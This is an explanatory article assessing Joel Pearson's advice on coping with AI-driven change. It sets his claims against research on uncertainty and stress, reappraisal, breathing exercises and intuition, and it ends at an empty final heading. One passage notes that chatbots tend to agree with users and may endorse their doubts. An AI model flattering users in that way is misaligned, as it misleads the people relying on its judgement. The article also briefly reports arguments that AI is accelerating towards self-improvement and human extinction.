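# Joel Pearson's advice on preparing people psychologically for AI-driven change

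## Why does Joel Pearson think people must prepare psychologically for AI?

Joel Pearson is an Australian cognitive neuroscientist who directs the Future Minds Lab at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He studied art and film before neuroscience, and is known for finding objective ways to measure experiences that many scientists thought too subjective to study, including intuition, mental imagery and aphantasia, the inability to picture things in the mind. He published *The Intuition Toolkit* in 2024. According to Money magazine's undated profile *He spent 20 years studying the mind then AI changed everything*, he changed direction after ChatGPT arrived. He had expected a well-known psychologist to explain what AI would do to people, but saw journalists turning to computer scientists instead, and decided that "nobody was talking about the human side of this". He now calls himself a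 "neurofuturist", a title he says he made up. UNSW lists him as Deputy Director of Human Readiness at its AI Institute and names Google, KPMG and Pixar among the companies that have hired him to prepare their leaders for AI. The speakers' bureau ICMI sells his keynote on its page *Professor Joel Pearson*, which tells firms adopting AI that a readiness plan for their staff "is a must". He therefore earns money from the need he describes, which is a reason to check his argument closely but not to dismiss it.

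Pearson made this argument most fully in a 2026 talk, published as UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Human vs Machine*. He argues that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI because AI scales up intelligence. It also improves exponentially while people expect linear change, which makes the future very hard to foresee. Human bodies react to an unforeseeable future as they do to a threat, he says, and people will need help to live with that.

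### Intelligence and exponential change

Pearson told his UNSW audience that it is a "categorical error" to treat AI as another invention like the printing press or the internet. He argued that jobs, schools and most relationships depend on human intelligence, so making intelligence cheap and plentiful will unsettle all of them at once. He calls this the "everything disruption", which covers trust, relationships, education, work and the economy. He expects it to make GDP more or less useless as a measure and eventually to change capitalism. When the host asked about the agricultural revolution, he answered that AI would be "much bigger".

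Pearson, speaking to Money magazine, compared AI to electricity, which people first saw as a better kind of candle before it gave them motors, refrigeration and cinema. The comparison supports his point that people misjudge a broad invention by its first use. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that AI has no precedent, because electricity also spread into nearly every part of life and people adapted to it. He needs to show that a machine that competes with people at thinking is a different kind of challenge, and so far he relies mainly on early signs, such as the shrinking number of entry-level jobs for graduates.

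Pearson illustrates exponential growth with a folded sheet of paper. Each fold doubles the thickness, so a sheet 0.1 millimetres thick would be about 105 metres thick after 20 folds and 107 kilometres after 30. After 42 folds it would be about 440,000 kilometres thick, more than the average distance to the Moon of about 384,000 kilometres. The last fold adds half the total. Someone who watched the first ten folds and projected them forward in a straight line would miss nearly all of the later growth, and Pearson thinks politicians and executives are making the same mistake about AI.

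Pearson said AI itself is "doubling in speed and capacity" every four to seven months, depending on the measure. The best-known such figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent with a two-hour "time horizon" should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record and every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, so Pearson's range is a fair reading. But the range is wide. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it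 doubled every four.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

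Pearson, however, claims more than METR measures. A time horizon does not measure speed or general capacity. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful,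 and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling rate therefore holds best for work that a machine can check. In March 2026, in ABC News' *Is AI making our brains lazier?* (2026), Pearson said that AI "and robotics" double every six months, although METR's task suite does not include robots.

AI's steady doubling is easy enough to project into next year, but it is harder to predict what people and companies will do with the result. Pearson told ABC News that companies are the bottleneck, because they hand AI to staff like any other software and fail to reorganise the work around it. Even if all development stopped today, he said, people would need years to make full use of what already exists. This strengthens his case for preparing now, since the disruption he expects no longer depends on further breakthroughs. But slow adoption also means that daily life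 may change much more slowly than the technology, and Pearson thinks a slower transition would hurt fewer people. Late in 2025 he had begun moving into the business of helping firms adopt AI faster. He says he pulled back when he realised that the work would speed up job losses.

### Does uncertainty cause stress?

Pearson's claim that uncertainty causes stress is the part of his argument closest to his own field. "Our brains have evolved to fear uncertainty," he said in a 2024 interview, reported in ABC's *Artificial intelligence has psychological impacts our brains might not be ready for*. In the UNSW talk, he said that being unable to predict the future is "like a venomous snake slithering by", that it triggers fear circuits in the amygdala, and that an "uncertainty pandemic" is spreading.

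In a well-known experiment at University College London, De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) tested how uncertainty affects stress in 45 healthy volunteers. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* describes 320 trials in which volunteers saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. Each time a snake appeared, the volunteer received a painful electric shock to the hand. The odds changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials. In some stretches one rock hid a snake 90 per cent of the time, in others 70 per cent, and in others both rocks had a 50 per cent chance of hiding one. Volunteers rated their stress 65 times during the experiment, and the researchers also recorded skin conductance and pupil size, though not in every volunteer.

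The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how uncertain that person was, and about what. They illustrate the kinds of uncertainty with football. A goalkeeper may slip in any match, which is chance; a supporter may not yet know how good the team is; and the manager may leave, which would change the team's chances. The first kind, which they call irreducible uncertainty, predicted stress best. It equals *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a shock, so it is 0.09 when *p* is 90 per cent and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent. Stress ratings rose with irreducible uncertainty even after the researchers allowed for how many shocks a person had just received. Measurements of the volunteers' pupils and skin followed the same pattern, showing more arousal when the chance of a shock was 50 per cent than when the volunteers were nearly sure that one was coming.

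This is good evidence that unpredictability adds to stress when something painful is at stake. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* also supports this, finding that an uncertain drop produced stronger responses than a standard stress test in which people hold a hand in icy water while someone watches. But both experiments studied short-term stress, which differs from years of worry about a career. Volunteers in the London task learned each outcome within seconds and knew the worst that could happen, while a student choosing a degree may wait five years for an answer and cannot list the possible outcomes. The student can also improve her odds in the meantime, whereas the volunteers' good guesses earned them money but did not prevent any shocks. De Berker and colleagues say they do not claim that chronic stress behaves like acute stress.

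Worry about AI is also largely worry that the rules are changing, and that kind of doubt was not what best predicted stress from moment to moment. But volunteers who reported more stress in their everyday lives did guess as though the odds were less stable, with a correlation of 0.39. That fits Pearson's view, though we can't tell from a correlation whether an unstable world had made these people stressed or stress had made the world seem unstable.

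The snake comparison overstates the finding. In the experiment, the snake stood for the shock, and uncertainty made the threat harder to bear. The researchers did not test uncertainty when nothing bad was at stake, and they measured pupils, skin and cortisol, not activity in the amygdala. They cite other work in which pupils also widened with risk in games played for rewards. Pearson points out that people pay for roller coasters and horror films, which would be odd if uncertainty alone were like a venomous animal. The volunteers whose stress tracked the odds most closely also guessed best, which the researchers take as a sign that this kind of stress helps people learn.

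Pearson's evidence for a "pandemic" comes from his encounters with people at his talks. Students have queued afterwards, some in tears, to ask whether a degree is still worth starting. Yet when he asked the UNSW audience whether uncertainty about AI was keeping them up at night, he counted "one or two hands". These encounters cannot establish how common the distress is.

Pearson concludes that people will need help even if the change is good. He points to lottery winners whose lives fell apart after they became rich, and says that lottery companies responded by bringing in change specialists. If a company hires such specialists to replace one system, he asked Money magazine, what should a society do during the biggest change in its history? He recommends measures ranging from daily habits for individuals to a national AI change plan.

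### The unpublished cascade model

Pearson's lab has also tried to model what widespread job losses would do to mental health. He told ABC News in March 2026 that unemployment, loss of purpose, anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and substance abuse all reinforce one another. A person who loses a job may start drinking, for instance, which makes it harder to get another job. When the lab raises unemployment in the model by 10, 20 or 30 per cent, the other problems increase too and then make one another worse.

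Suppose that in such a loop, illness and addiction put another 30 people out of work for every 100 who lose their jobs. Those 30 lead to 9 more, and the total settles at about 143. If every 100 led to another 100, the total would keep growing. The strength of the loop therefore determines whether the damage can "cascade out of control", as Pearson put it, and he has given no figure for that strength. He said that the speed of the job losses made a big difference and that the lab had found no particular breaking point. He also cautioned that the model is meant only to show that the problems are connected, not to produce accurate numbers. His own guess about unemployment is milder than the model's inputs. In the UNSW talk he imagined the rate rising from 5 to 6 to 7 per cent, perhaps followed by a steep jump, and said he did not know whether it would pass 10 per cent.

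The programme's presenter told listeners to treat the work with caution because it is unpublished and unreviewed. A search of the preprint server arXiv still finds no paper describing it, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Until the lab releases the equations, outsiders can check only the individual links in the proposed cascade. The evidence that unemployment leads to illness is strong. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice (2026)*, a review, reports that unemployment worsens mental health in studies from around the world, and that job loss after plant closures raised the risk of suicide, alcohol-related disease and death overall. A cascade also requires illness to cause further unemployment, which needs separate evidence.

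In *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, Occhipinti, Hynes, Prodan and colleagues (2024) simulated firms' investment in AI relative to labour to look for a self-reinforcing recession, in which weak employment and weak demand worsen each other. They found that even a moderate shift towards AI could leave more workers unemployed or underused. This makes some kind of cascade more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the one Pearson describes, which is psychological rather than economic.

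### Extinction risk and active optimism

Pearson puts all of this ahead of the risk of AI wiping out humanity. In the UNSW talk he called extinction a hypothesis with a "nonzero probability" that relies on people's tendency to attribute human and animal motives to machines. He said it deserves attention but lies "somewhere in the future", while AI is already disrupting work and relationships. He also thinks the psychological side of AI is neglected. By his account, he heard countries discuss governance and model safety at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in 2025, but none raised the psychological side.

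People who rank the dangers the other way mainly dispute the timing. In November 2026 METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic, Claude's developer, was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, and expects that such a fast change would probably kill everyone. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The weak results on tasks requiring judgement give some reason to think a bottleneck is possible.

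Pearson's ranking is hard to reconcile with his own premises. If people underrate exponential change, they should distrust estimates like "somewhere in the future". The fact that a harm has already begun makes it more certain, but is little help in comparing it with even a low probability of everyone dying. His complaint about human motives is relevant to what a superintelligent system would do, but not to the timelines, which start from the measured speed of research. He has a stronger case that job losses and anxiety need attention whatever one believes about extinction, and that few of the people working on AI safety are trained to deal with them.

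Despite his warnings, Pearson calls himself an optimist, but he told ABC News, "I'm not going to sit back and go, everything's going to be fine." He expects "some kind of AI utopia" in 10 to 20 years, with cures for diseases and progress on climate change, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He thinks governments and individuals must act quickly to limit the harm before then. In the UNSW talk, he compared the task to building a bridge over a dark valley, wide and strong enough for eight billion people, and said the work should already have started.

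## How does he advise people to handle uncertainty and stress?

Pearson's advice to individuals has become more practical since 2024. That year he told ABC that people should work out "the core essentials of being human" and build a life that did not depend on what happened in technology. He suggested walks in nature and time with loved ones, and said he was trying to use AI to do more of the things he enjoys. When the same ABC programme asked him in March 2026 whether his advice had changed, he said people should keep doing all that, but that it was time to think about resilience and uncertainty as well, and to learn the "toolkits" they would need for the next two decades.

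Pearson's advice developed gradually. In April 2025 he discussed how to lead in uncertainty on the business podcast The Inner Chief (2025). By December he was recommending psychological toolkits in *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Ross Dawson. He gave the fullest version of this advice in his 2026 talk for UNSW Centre for Ideas, where he went through the techniques one by one.

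For example, an accounts clerk might hear that her company may use AI to cut her team from five people to two within three months. If the company picked names at random, she would have a 60 per cent chance of losing her job, which is close to the even odds at which the volunteers in the London snake experiment felt most stressed.

### Accepting uncertainty

Pearson would first advise the clerk to accept that she cannot know whether she will keep her job. In the talk he compared fighting uncertainty to struggling in quicksand, and said that people who try to surround themselves with certainty burn themselves out. He would then tell her that her anxiety is normal. He said that all animals react to uncertainty this way, and that the reaction does not come from a lack of education or intelligence. Hearing this could keep her from also worrying that a more capable person would take the news better.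 But she might then treat weeks of sleeplessness as normal too, and Pearson did not say when someone should see a doctor.

The quicksand comparison goes too far, because the clerk can resolve some of her uncertainty. She can ask when the company will decide and what redundancy pay it offers, and work out how many months her savings would last. Acceptance makes sense for whatever she still doesn't know. Simone Stolzoff, who wrote *How To Not Know*, told Allison in *What Our AI Predictions Reveal About Us* that advice to embrace uncertainty can amount to "gaslighting". He argues that people find uncertainty easier to bear when they are sure of some other parts of their lives. Pearson's 2024 advice is closer to this than his quicksand comparison is. If the clerk has lunch with her family every Sunday, she can count on that whether or not she keeps her job.

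Barbara Wilby, the leadership coach who shared the stage with Pearson, suggested another step. She asks anxious clients to say exactly what they fear, then to recall a time when they handled a similar fear successfully. The clerk may find she fears missing a mortgage payment more than leaving the company, and she can discuss the mortgage with her bank.

### Reframing fear as excitement

Pearson next recommends cognitive reframing, which means changing how one interprets a situation in order to change the emotion it causes. He asks people to expose themselves to a little uncertainty every day, sit with the discomfort, and practise seeing the situation as full of opportunity. His examples of enjoyable uncertainty include roller coasters, horror films and meals where diners don't know what the chef will serve. He says the brain responds to exciting and frightening uncertainty in much the same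 way, so the difference is "just that story you wrap around it". He expects reframing to become more automatic with practice. He doesn't set particular exercises, but the clerk might volunteer for a task she has never done, notice her unease and try calling it excitement.

The behavioural scientist Alison Wood Brooks tested the relabelling part of this idea in *Get excited* (2014), in several experiments where people sang karaoke, spoke in public or did mathematics. Those who reinterpreted their nerves as excitement felt more excited and performed better than those who tried to calm down, even though most people think calming down is best. The likely reason, suggested by *Making sense of sensation*, is that anxiety and excitement both involve high arousal and anticipation, so a speaker with a racing heart can move from one to the other without relaxing first.

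This is good evidence that reframing helps before a performance. If the clerk has to make the case for her team to senior managers, telling herself that she is excited may well help. But she will spend most of her three months waiting, with nothing to perform, and excitement is not much use to someone lying awake at night.

She also has to choose whether to reinterpret her situation or her body's response to it. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* separates experiments on these two approaches. Reinterpreting the situation has helped people's hearts and blood vessels respond as if to a challenge rather than a threat, and early evidence suggests it improves performance. In some of these experiments, however, people learned to see the task as a chance to gain money with no negative consequences, and the clerk could not honestly say that about losing her salary.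 She could still reinterpret her body's response. *Making sense of sensation* gives a neutral way to do this: a racing heart can simply mean that the body is getting ready, which is true whatever the company decides.

Pearson's roller coaster example has the same difficulty. The rider chose to get on, knows when the ride will end and expects to walk away unhurt. Pearson calls such cases "controlled uncertainty", and earlier in the evening he had said that people find change most uncomfortable when they have no control over it. So control and safety probably matter at least as much as the story people tell themselves. His children are a better example. He told ABC News that when a plan falls through, they tell him it doesn't matter and list other things the family could do. If the clerk listed other employers who need her skills, she would improve her prospects as well as her mood.

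The daily practice resembles exposure, a standard treatment for anxiety disorders. Patients face a feared situation in manageable steps and learn that the expected disaster does not happen, or that they can bear it. Therapists use similar exercises with people who find uncertainty itself intolerable. But they usually treat fear that is out of proportion to the danger, and the clerk's fear may be realistic. Trying unfamiliar tasks could teach her that most surprises are harmless, though it is less clear that this would make her calmer about losing her income.

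### Naming feelings

Pearson also wants people to notice stress earlier. He told Dawson in *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition* that some people have little idea they are anxious "until they're bursting or shouting at someone". In the UNSW talk he recommended an app called How We Feel, which he said he had no connection to. It prompts users at different times of day to choose a colour and then a very specific word for how they feel. He says repeating this trains people to recognise their emotions, a skill he also considers necessary for knowing when to trust intuition.

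After two weeks, the clerk might see that her "stress" is dread before the Monday team meeting and resentment after it. She would then know when to use a calming technique, and she might decide to ask her manager why the meetings never include any news. Naming the feelings is useful here because it helps her decide what to do. Someone who already checks her anxiety for much of the day may benefit less from several more reminders to do so.

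### Box breathing

Pearson suggests box breathing when people notice that they are tense. This usually means breathing in for four seconds, holding for four, breathing out for four and holding for four again. He says counting is important because it occupies the mind and stops thoughts "going everywhere".

McAllister, Martaindale and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a task the clerk may soon face. In *Box breathing and prolonged exhalation reduces markers of physiological stress reactivity*, they randomly assigned 66 young adults to box breathing, occasional long exhalations or normal breathing. Participants did their assigned breathing for five minutes, then had five minutes to convince two judges on a video call that they were strong candidates for a job. The judges were a recording, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone had noticed. After the speech, participants did the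 breathing for another minute and then took a short set of mental tests.

From before the speech to just after the tests, heart rate rose by 4.4 beats a minute in people who breathed normally and fell by 6.4 in those who did box breathing. Alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that increases under stress, rose only in the normal-breathing group. Anxiety scores also rose only in that group, but this result is weaker because its members happened to be less anxious than the others before the breathing began, and all three groups ended up about equally anxious. The breathing made no difference to arithmetic or colour-naming scores. Cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise in any group, which the researchers attributed to their shortened and interrupted version of the test.

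The long-exhalation group did almost as well with much less effort. They took one deep breath every 30 seconds, breathing in for three seconds and out for six, and otherwise breathed as usual. Their heart rate fell by 5.3 beats a minute. This suggests constant counting may matter less than Pearson thinks, although these participants also had a timer to follow. However, *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health*, a review, lists distraction as one way box breathing might work.

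McAllister and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the app. Pearson presents naming feelings as a way to become aware of one's physiology, but the changes in participants' anxiety were almost unrelated to the changes in their alpha-amylase. Although one enzyme is a narrow measure of the body's state, the clerk could describe her feelings accurately and be wrong about how stressed her body is.

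*Brief structured respiration practices enhance mood and reduce physiological arousal* (Balban, Neri and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer trial that compared three breathing exercises with mindfulness meditation, each practised for five minutes a day over a month. According to MDedge's *‘Sighing’ tops mindfulness for reduced stress, improved mood*, the breathing exercises improved mood more than meditation did, and cyclic sighing had the best results. *Breathe with the Waves (BWW)* describes cyclic sighing as a deep breath in through the nose, a second, shorter one on top of it, and a long breath out through the mouth. If the clerk wants only one exercise, this trial gives her more reason to choose cyclic sighing than box breathing.

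PsyPost's *Breathwork may improve mood and change physiological states* notes that the trial's sample was fairly small and that the researchers, working remotely because of COVID-19, could not easily tell whether people had kept up the practice. The trial also had no group that did nothing, so it cannot show how much better people would have felt after a month without any practice.

Slow breathing can even feel unpleasant at first. In *Emotional Intelligence Training*, 61 people breathed slowly for five minutes and, for comparison, rested for five minutes. The breathing increased activity in the vagus nerve, which helps to slow the heart, but afterwards people felt more stressed and less positive. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that beginners may find such slow breathing uncomfortable. This supports Pearson's insistence on building the habit in advance, so that the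 clerk isn't trying box breathing for the first time outside her manager's office.

### Stress and recovery

Box breathing and reframing can work against each other. The breathing lowers arousal, whereas reframing keeps it and relabels it, and in Brooks's experiments people who tried to calm down did worse. Pearson's account of stress suggests when to use each. In the talk he said that the right amount of short-term stress improves performance and thinking, while too much makes both worse. An animal may spend a few minutes in mortal danger and relax for the rest of the day, but people worry about work, relationships and mortgages for months, which he says keeps the body on alert at the expense of its other functions. He wants people to be able to raise their stress when they need to perform and lower it afterwards, much as athletes do with physical effort. On this view, the clerk would use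 her nerves to give Thursday's presentation and do her breathing exercises that night.

McAllister and colleagues similarly distinguish the short-term stress response, which they describe as generally adaptive, from repeated or chronic stress, which they link to inflammation, high blood pressure and a greater risk of heart disease. They also say it is unclear whether keeping the heart rate down during a speech helps or blunts a useful reaction.

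Pearson also recommends good sleep, exercise, saunas and cold exposure as general habits for managing stress. Cold is a surprising choice, since psychologists use icy water to cause stress in the laboratory. He may value it as practice in recovering from stress, but he did not explain the choice in the talk.

Pearson uses "resilience" to mean having habits that help a person recover quickly from a setback. He rejects the idea that a resilient person is "bulletproof" and never gets knocked down. He told Money magazine that the people who adapt best to AI will be the most resilient, not necessarily the most technical. If the clerk loses her job and spends a week in tears, she has not failed at resilience by his definition. A better sign of her resilience would be how soon she sleeps properly, sees friends and starts applying for work.

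This definition is kinder than the one he rejects, and it gives people something to practise. But the clerk's savings and whether anyone is hiring will also affect how fast she recovers. Pearson's own cascade model suggests that some people with excellent habits will recover slowly.

### Does the advice work for a lasting threat?

Most of the people in these experiments were in a very different position from the clerk. McAllister and colleagues excluded anyone who had diagnosed anxiety or depression or had been through a major stressor, such as a divorce, in the previous 30 days. Their participants could also forget about the speech once it was over. The clerk will go back to the same office every morning for three months, and her income will still be at risk after she finishes her breathing exercises.

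The techniques could still help her. If chronic stress harms people by keeping the body on alert, a few calm periods each day might reduce the harm even though the threat remains. To find out, researchers would have to follow people in her situation for months and measure their sleep and health as well as their heart rate after a speech. They would also have to work out how much practice is needed, because according to *Breathe with the Waves*, no study has established how long someone must do box breathing or cyclic sighing before it reduces stress.

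Calming down could also do harm. Fear may push the clerk to update her CV, spend less and call former colleagues, much as stress seemed to help the London volunteers learn. If she feels so calm that she puts off these tasks, the techniques will have made her worse off. She would do better to use them when worry stops her from sleeping or thinking, and to put some of the energy she saves into looking for work.

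The publicity for Pearson's talks promises more than this evidence can support. Oxley College's *The Psychology of Thriving in an AI World* (2026), which advertised his 19 February keynote, offered "science-backed strategies" and said he would show people how to turn anxiety about AI into a "competitive advantage". The experiments give some support for calling the strategies science-backed, at least for stress that lasts minutes, but they did not test whether anyone gained an advantage at work.

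### The free toolkits

Near the end of the UNSW talk, Pearson said he and his colleagues were trying to build psychological toolkits that everyone could use "as a free service". A search found no released version, though some material may be available on his websites. The individual techniques cost little or nothing, so people can start without waiting for the toolkit. It would mainly help people keep using the techniques and let researchers test the whole programme on those whose jobs are at risk.

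*Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions* offers one model for such a test. The researchers gave physicians either a six-minute box-breathing video or an eight-minute mindfulness recording through a phone app, to use only during set phases. They could then compare each physician's daily stress in those phases with the same physician's stress at other times. A similar trial of Pearson's toolkit would need to run for much longer than a few weeks, and should include some people who get practical help, such as career advice or money, instead of the exercises.

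## How does he advise people to think and decide when AI can do it for them?

Pearson wants people to notice their emotions partly so that they can judge when to trust a gut feeling. AI makes that judgement harder because a chatbot will now give a reasoned answer to almost any question, and people have to decide what to do when it conflicts with their gut feeling. His rules for trusting intuition grew out of laboratory work he began years before ChatGPT. "Cognitive upsizing", his advice for keeping the mind fit while AI does more of the work, is newer.

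### What he means by intuition

Pearson became curious about intuition while reading academic papers. He told the magazine Good Weekend that some papers gave him a feeling, within a paragraph or two, that something was wrong. He made a note and read on, and those papers more often turned out to have a real fault, such as a missing control condition. But he may also have read them more suspiciously, so the idea needed a proper test.

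When Pearson and his PhD student Galang Lufityanto began, they could find no single clear idea of what intuition was. According to UNSW (2024), they settled on "the learned productive use of unconscious information for better decisions or actions". "Learned" rules out inborn reactions such as hunger, and "unconscious" rules out reasons that a person could spell out. "Productive" rules out feelings that lead someone astray, but a person can't know which feelings those are until she sees the result. Pearson's five rules are his attempt to help her tell beforehand.

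### The 2016 experiment

Lufityanto, Donkin and Pearson tested the idea in *Measuring Intuition* (2016). Volunteers watched dots moving on one side of a screen and judged whether they were drifting left or right. The other side showed a flashing square of colour, which sometimes concealed a picture of something pleasant, such as a puppy or a baby, or threatening, such as a gun or a snake.

The researchers hid the pictures with continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a bright, rapidly changing pattern that keeps the viewer from noticing the picture shown to the other eye. (The method relies on competition between the eyes, although Live Science's *The Science of Intuition* attributes the effect to pictures that flashed by too fast to see.) The pictures also gave a clue to which way the dots were moving. Pleasant ones might appear with dots moving right, for example, and threatening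 ones with dots moving left. A volunteer could learn this link without knowing it existed.

The hidden pictures made people slightly more accurate. Bingham (2017), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Measuring Intuition*, puts the gain at about 3 per cent over scrambled pictures, or two or three more correct answers for someone who normally gets 70 in 100 right. People also answered faster and felt more confident. When the researchers reversed the link between pictures and directions, the gain in accuracy disappeared. This is the most convincing part of the result, because a general jolt from seeing a snake would still have improved accuracy after the reversal.

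The last experiment also measured sweating. The researchers modelled each decision as a running total of evidence that triggers an answer once it gets high enough. The model described the data accurately when the total included signals from the skin as well as from the dots. Pearson takes this as support for the idea that people feel intuition in the body.

By Bingham's count, the four experiments had 16, 16, 16 and 22 participants, and the researchers excluded a third of the original volunteers from the first experiment because they did not get better at judging the dots. Because the gain and the groups were both so small, another laboratory needs to repeat the work with more people. Bingham also doubts that random dots resemble the situations where people use intuition, such as predicting what other drivers will do. It is hard to prove that a picture was completely hidden, since someone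 who glimpses a vague shape may still say she saw nothing.

Ben Newell, a psychologist at Pearson's own university and a leading sceptic, considers the role of the unconscious "vastly over-emphasised", according to UNSW's *We're in control* (2023). He and David Shanks of University College London argue in their book, *Open Minded*, that much of the evidence for the unconscious's role fails to replicate, according to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*. An extract from the book, The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, describes a well-known study in which people chose between imaginary cars. Of those who solved anagrams before choosing, 60 per cent picked the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about the choice. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, it made no difference whether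 they chose at once, after thinking or after a distraction.

Newell and Shanks criticise a stronger claim than Pearson makes, that the mind can solve complicated problems while a person does something else. Pearson's volunteers were looking at the dots and trying to answer, and a hidden clue helped them slightly. Newell denies that information outside awareness *strongly* influences decisions, and a gain of 3 per cent is not a strong influence. Newell and Pearson could both be right, in which case the experiment shows that intuition exists but gives no one a reason to rely heavily on it.

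### The five SMILE rules

The rules spell SMILE: self-awareness, mastery, instincts and addictions, low probability, and environment. Pearson says people should check all five before acting on an intuition.

The mastery rule has the best support from the experiment. Pearson says intuition works only after the brain has learned which signs go with good and bad outcomes, so a person who has never played chess has no chess intuition to use. The volunteers likewise gained only from a link they'd had the chance to learn. Newell and Shanks give another example, though they use it to argue against the role of the unconscious. The writer Malcolm Gladwell, who made quick judgements famous in *Blink*, tried to predict from short videos which marriages would last, and did no better than chance. Researchers who had studied such videos carefully could predict which would last.

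Self-awareness means not trusting intuition when one is very emotional, whether from a fight or falling in love. In *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition*, he explained that intuition arrives as a faint feeling in the gut, chest or palms, and that a strong emotion masks it. The sweating data make this plausible, but the researchers did not test whether upsetting people removed the benefit.

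Pearson's rule about environment is that intuition learned in one place may fail in another. His example is an American baseball scout in Japan, who knows the game but may misread the players' body language. The experiment's closest parallel is the reversed pictures, but they changed what the clue meant, not where the volunteers were. The rule depends more on other research into how memory links what people learn to where they learn it.

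The other two rules are based on almost nothing from the experiment. "Low probability" covers judgements about odds in general, and Pearson bases it on the very large literature on how badly people make them. For example, a swimmer who thinks of sharks feels a strong warning, however rare attacks are. "Instincts and addictions" mostly follows from his definition of intuition, since wanting to eat a whole block of chocolate is an urge, not an intuition. The definition excludes addictions less clearly, because people learn to crave social media or gambling. Those cravings fail his definition only because they are unproductive, which is hard for the person who has them to recognise.

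### When gut feeling and AI disagree

Dawson asked Pearson about an experienced executive who must decide on an acquisition that could determine whether her company succeeds or fails. An AI system recommends the acquisition and explains its reasoning, but the recommendation feels wrong to her.

Pearson would have her go through the five rules first, asking whether she is stressed about something else, has slept, and knows this kind of business. If she passes, she should ask the AI about its track record and sources, including whether all its information describes the past. She should also tell it her gut feeling and see how it responds. If the AI's answer still conflicts with her intuition, Pearson would take each case separately, but he would "maybe lean towards the AI" if she has plenty of time and towards intuition if she has only 15 or 20 minutes.

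Under his own rules, most executives would have to stop before that last step. Few people make more than a handful of such acquisitions, and they may wait years to learn how each one turned out, so they have little chance to gain mastery. Whether a deal will pay off is also a question of odds, which is another reason not to rely on intuition. Pearson treats a shortage of time as a reason to use intuition, but a 20-minute deadline on the biggest decision of her career will probably make her anxious. That anxiety would often rule intuition out, so she would do better to ask for another day.

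Her feeling may still be useful if it is about something more specific. Suppose the other company's finance chief hesitated when she asked about his largest customer. She has sat through hundreds of these meetings and often found out later who was hiding something. The AI was not in the room. She can ask to see that customer's contract, and if it expires in March, she can use that fact to make her case instead of her feeling.

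Leaning towards the AI when there is time makes sense only if she uses that time to check it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to be right or wrong. These people did better than those working alone when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong, and using it made them more confident even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Frankel's *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (2025) reports a survey of 319 professionals by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which those with more confidence in AI said they thought less critically when they used it.

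The order of the steps also matters. Michael Gerlich, who studies AI use at SBS Swiss Business School, warned Frankel about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. An executive who reads the AI's recommendation before consulting her gut may no longer have an independent feeling to compare with it, so she should write down her own view first. Telling the AI about her doubts is also risky, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users may endorse those doubts.

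There is less evidence about hurried decisions. In the large car-choice experiment, people who chose immediately did as well as those who deliberated, but they had nothing at stake and no AI to consult. How much time someone has is a weak guide to whether she should trust her own judgment or the AI's. A better guide is which of the two has more often been right about this kind of decision.

### What rapid change does to intuition

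Pearson's publisher, Simon & Schuster, words his last rule as "Use intuition only in familiar and predictable contexts". He also says AI is about to make life unfamiliar and unpredictable. If he is right about both, people should trust their intuition less in the coming years, at least in the parts of life that AI is changing.

This could happen to the accounts clerk whose team may shrink. After ten years, she can sense a bad invoice before she finds the mistake, because careless suppliers tend to produce untidy invoices. Once AI writes the invoices, the wrong ones look as neat as the rest, so noticing untidiness no longer helps her much. Her hunches would become useful again only after she had seen many of the new mistakes and found out each time that they were mistakes.

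In a talk for UNSW Centre for Ideas, Pearson said that intuition fails when people try to grasp exponential change. He also told ABC News that people who can "unlearn" old habits and adopt a beginner's mindset will have an edge. But by his rule that intuition requires mastery, a beginner has no intuition worth trusting. Someone who unlearns her old job will have to reason things out, or ask the AI, until she has learned the new one.

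### Cognitive upsizing

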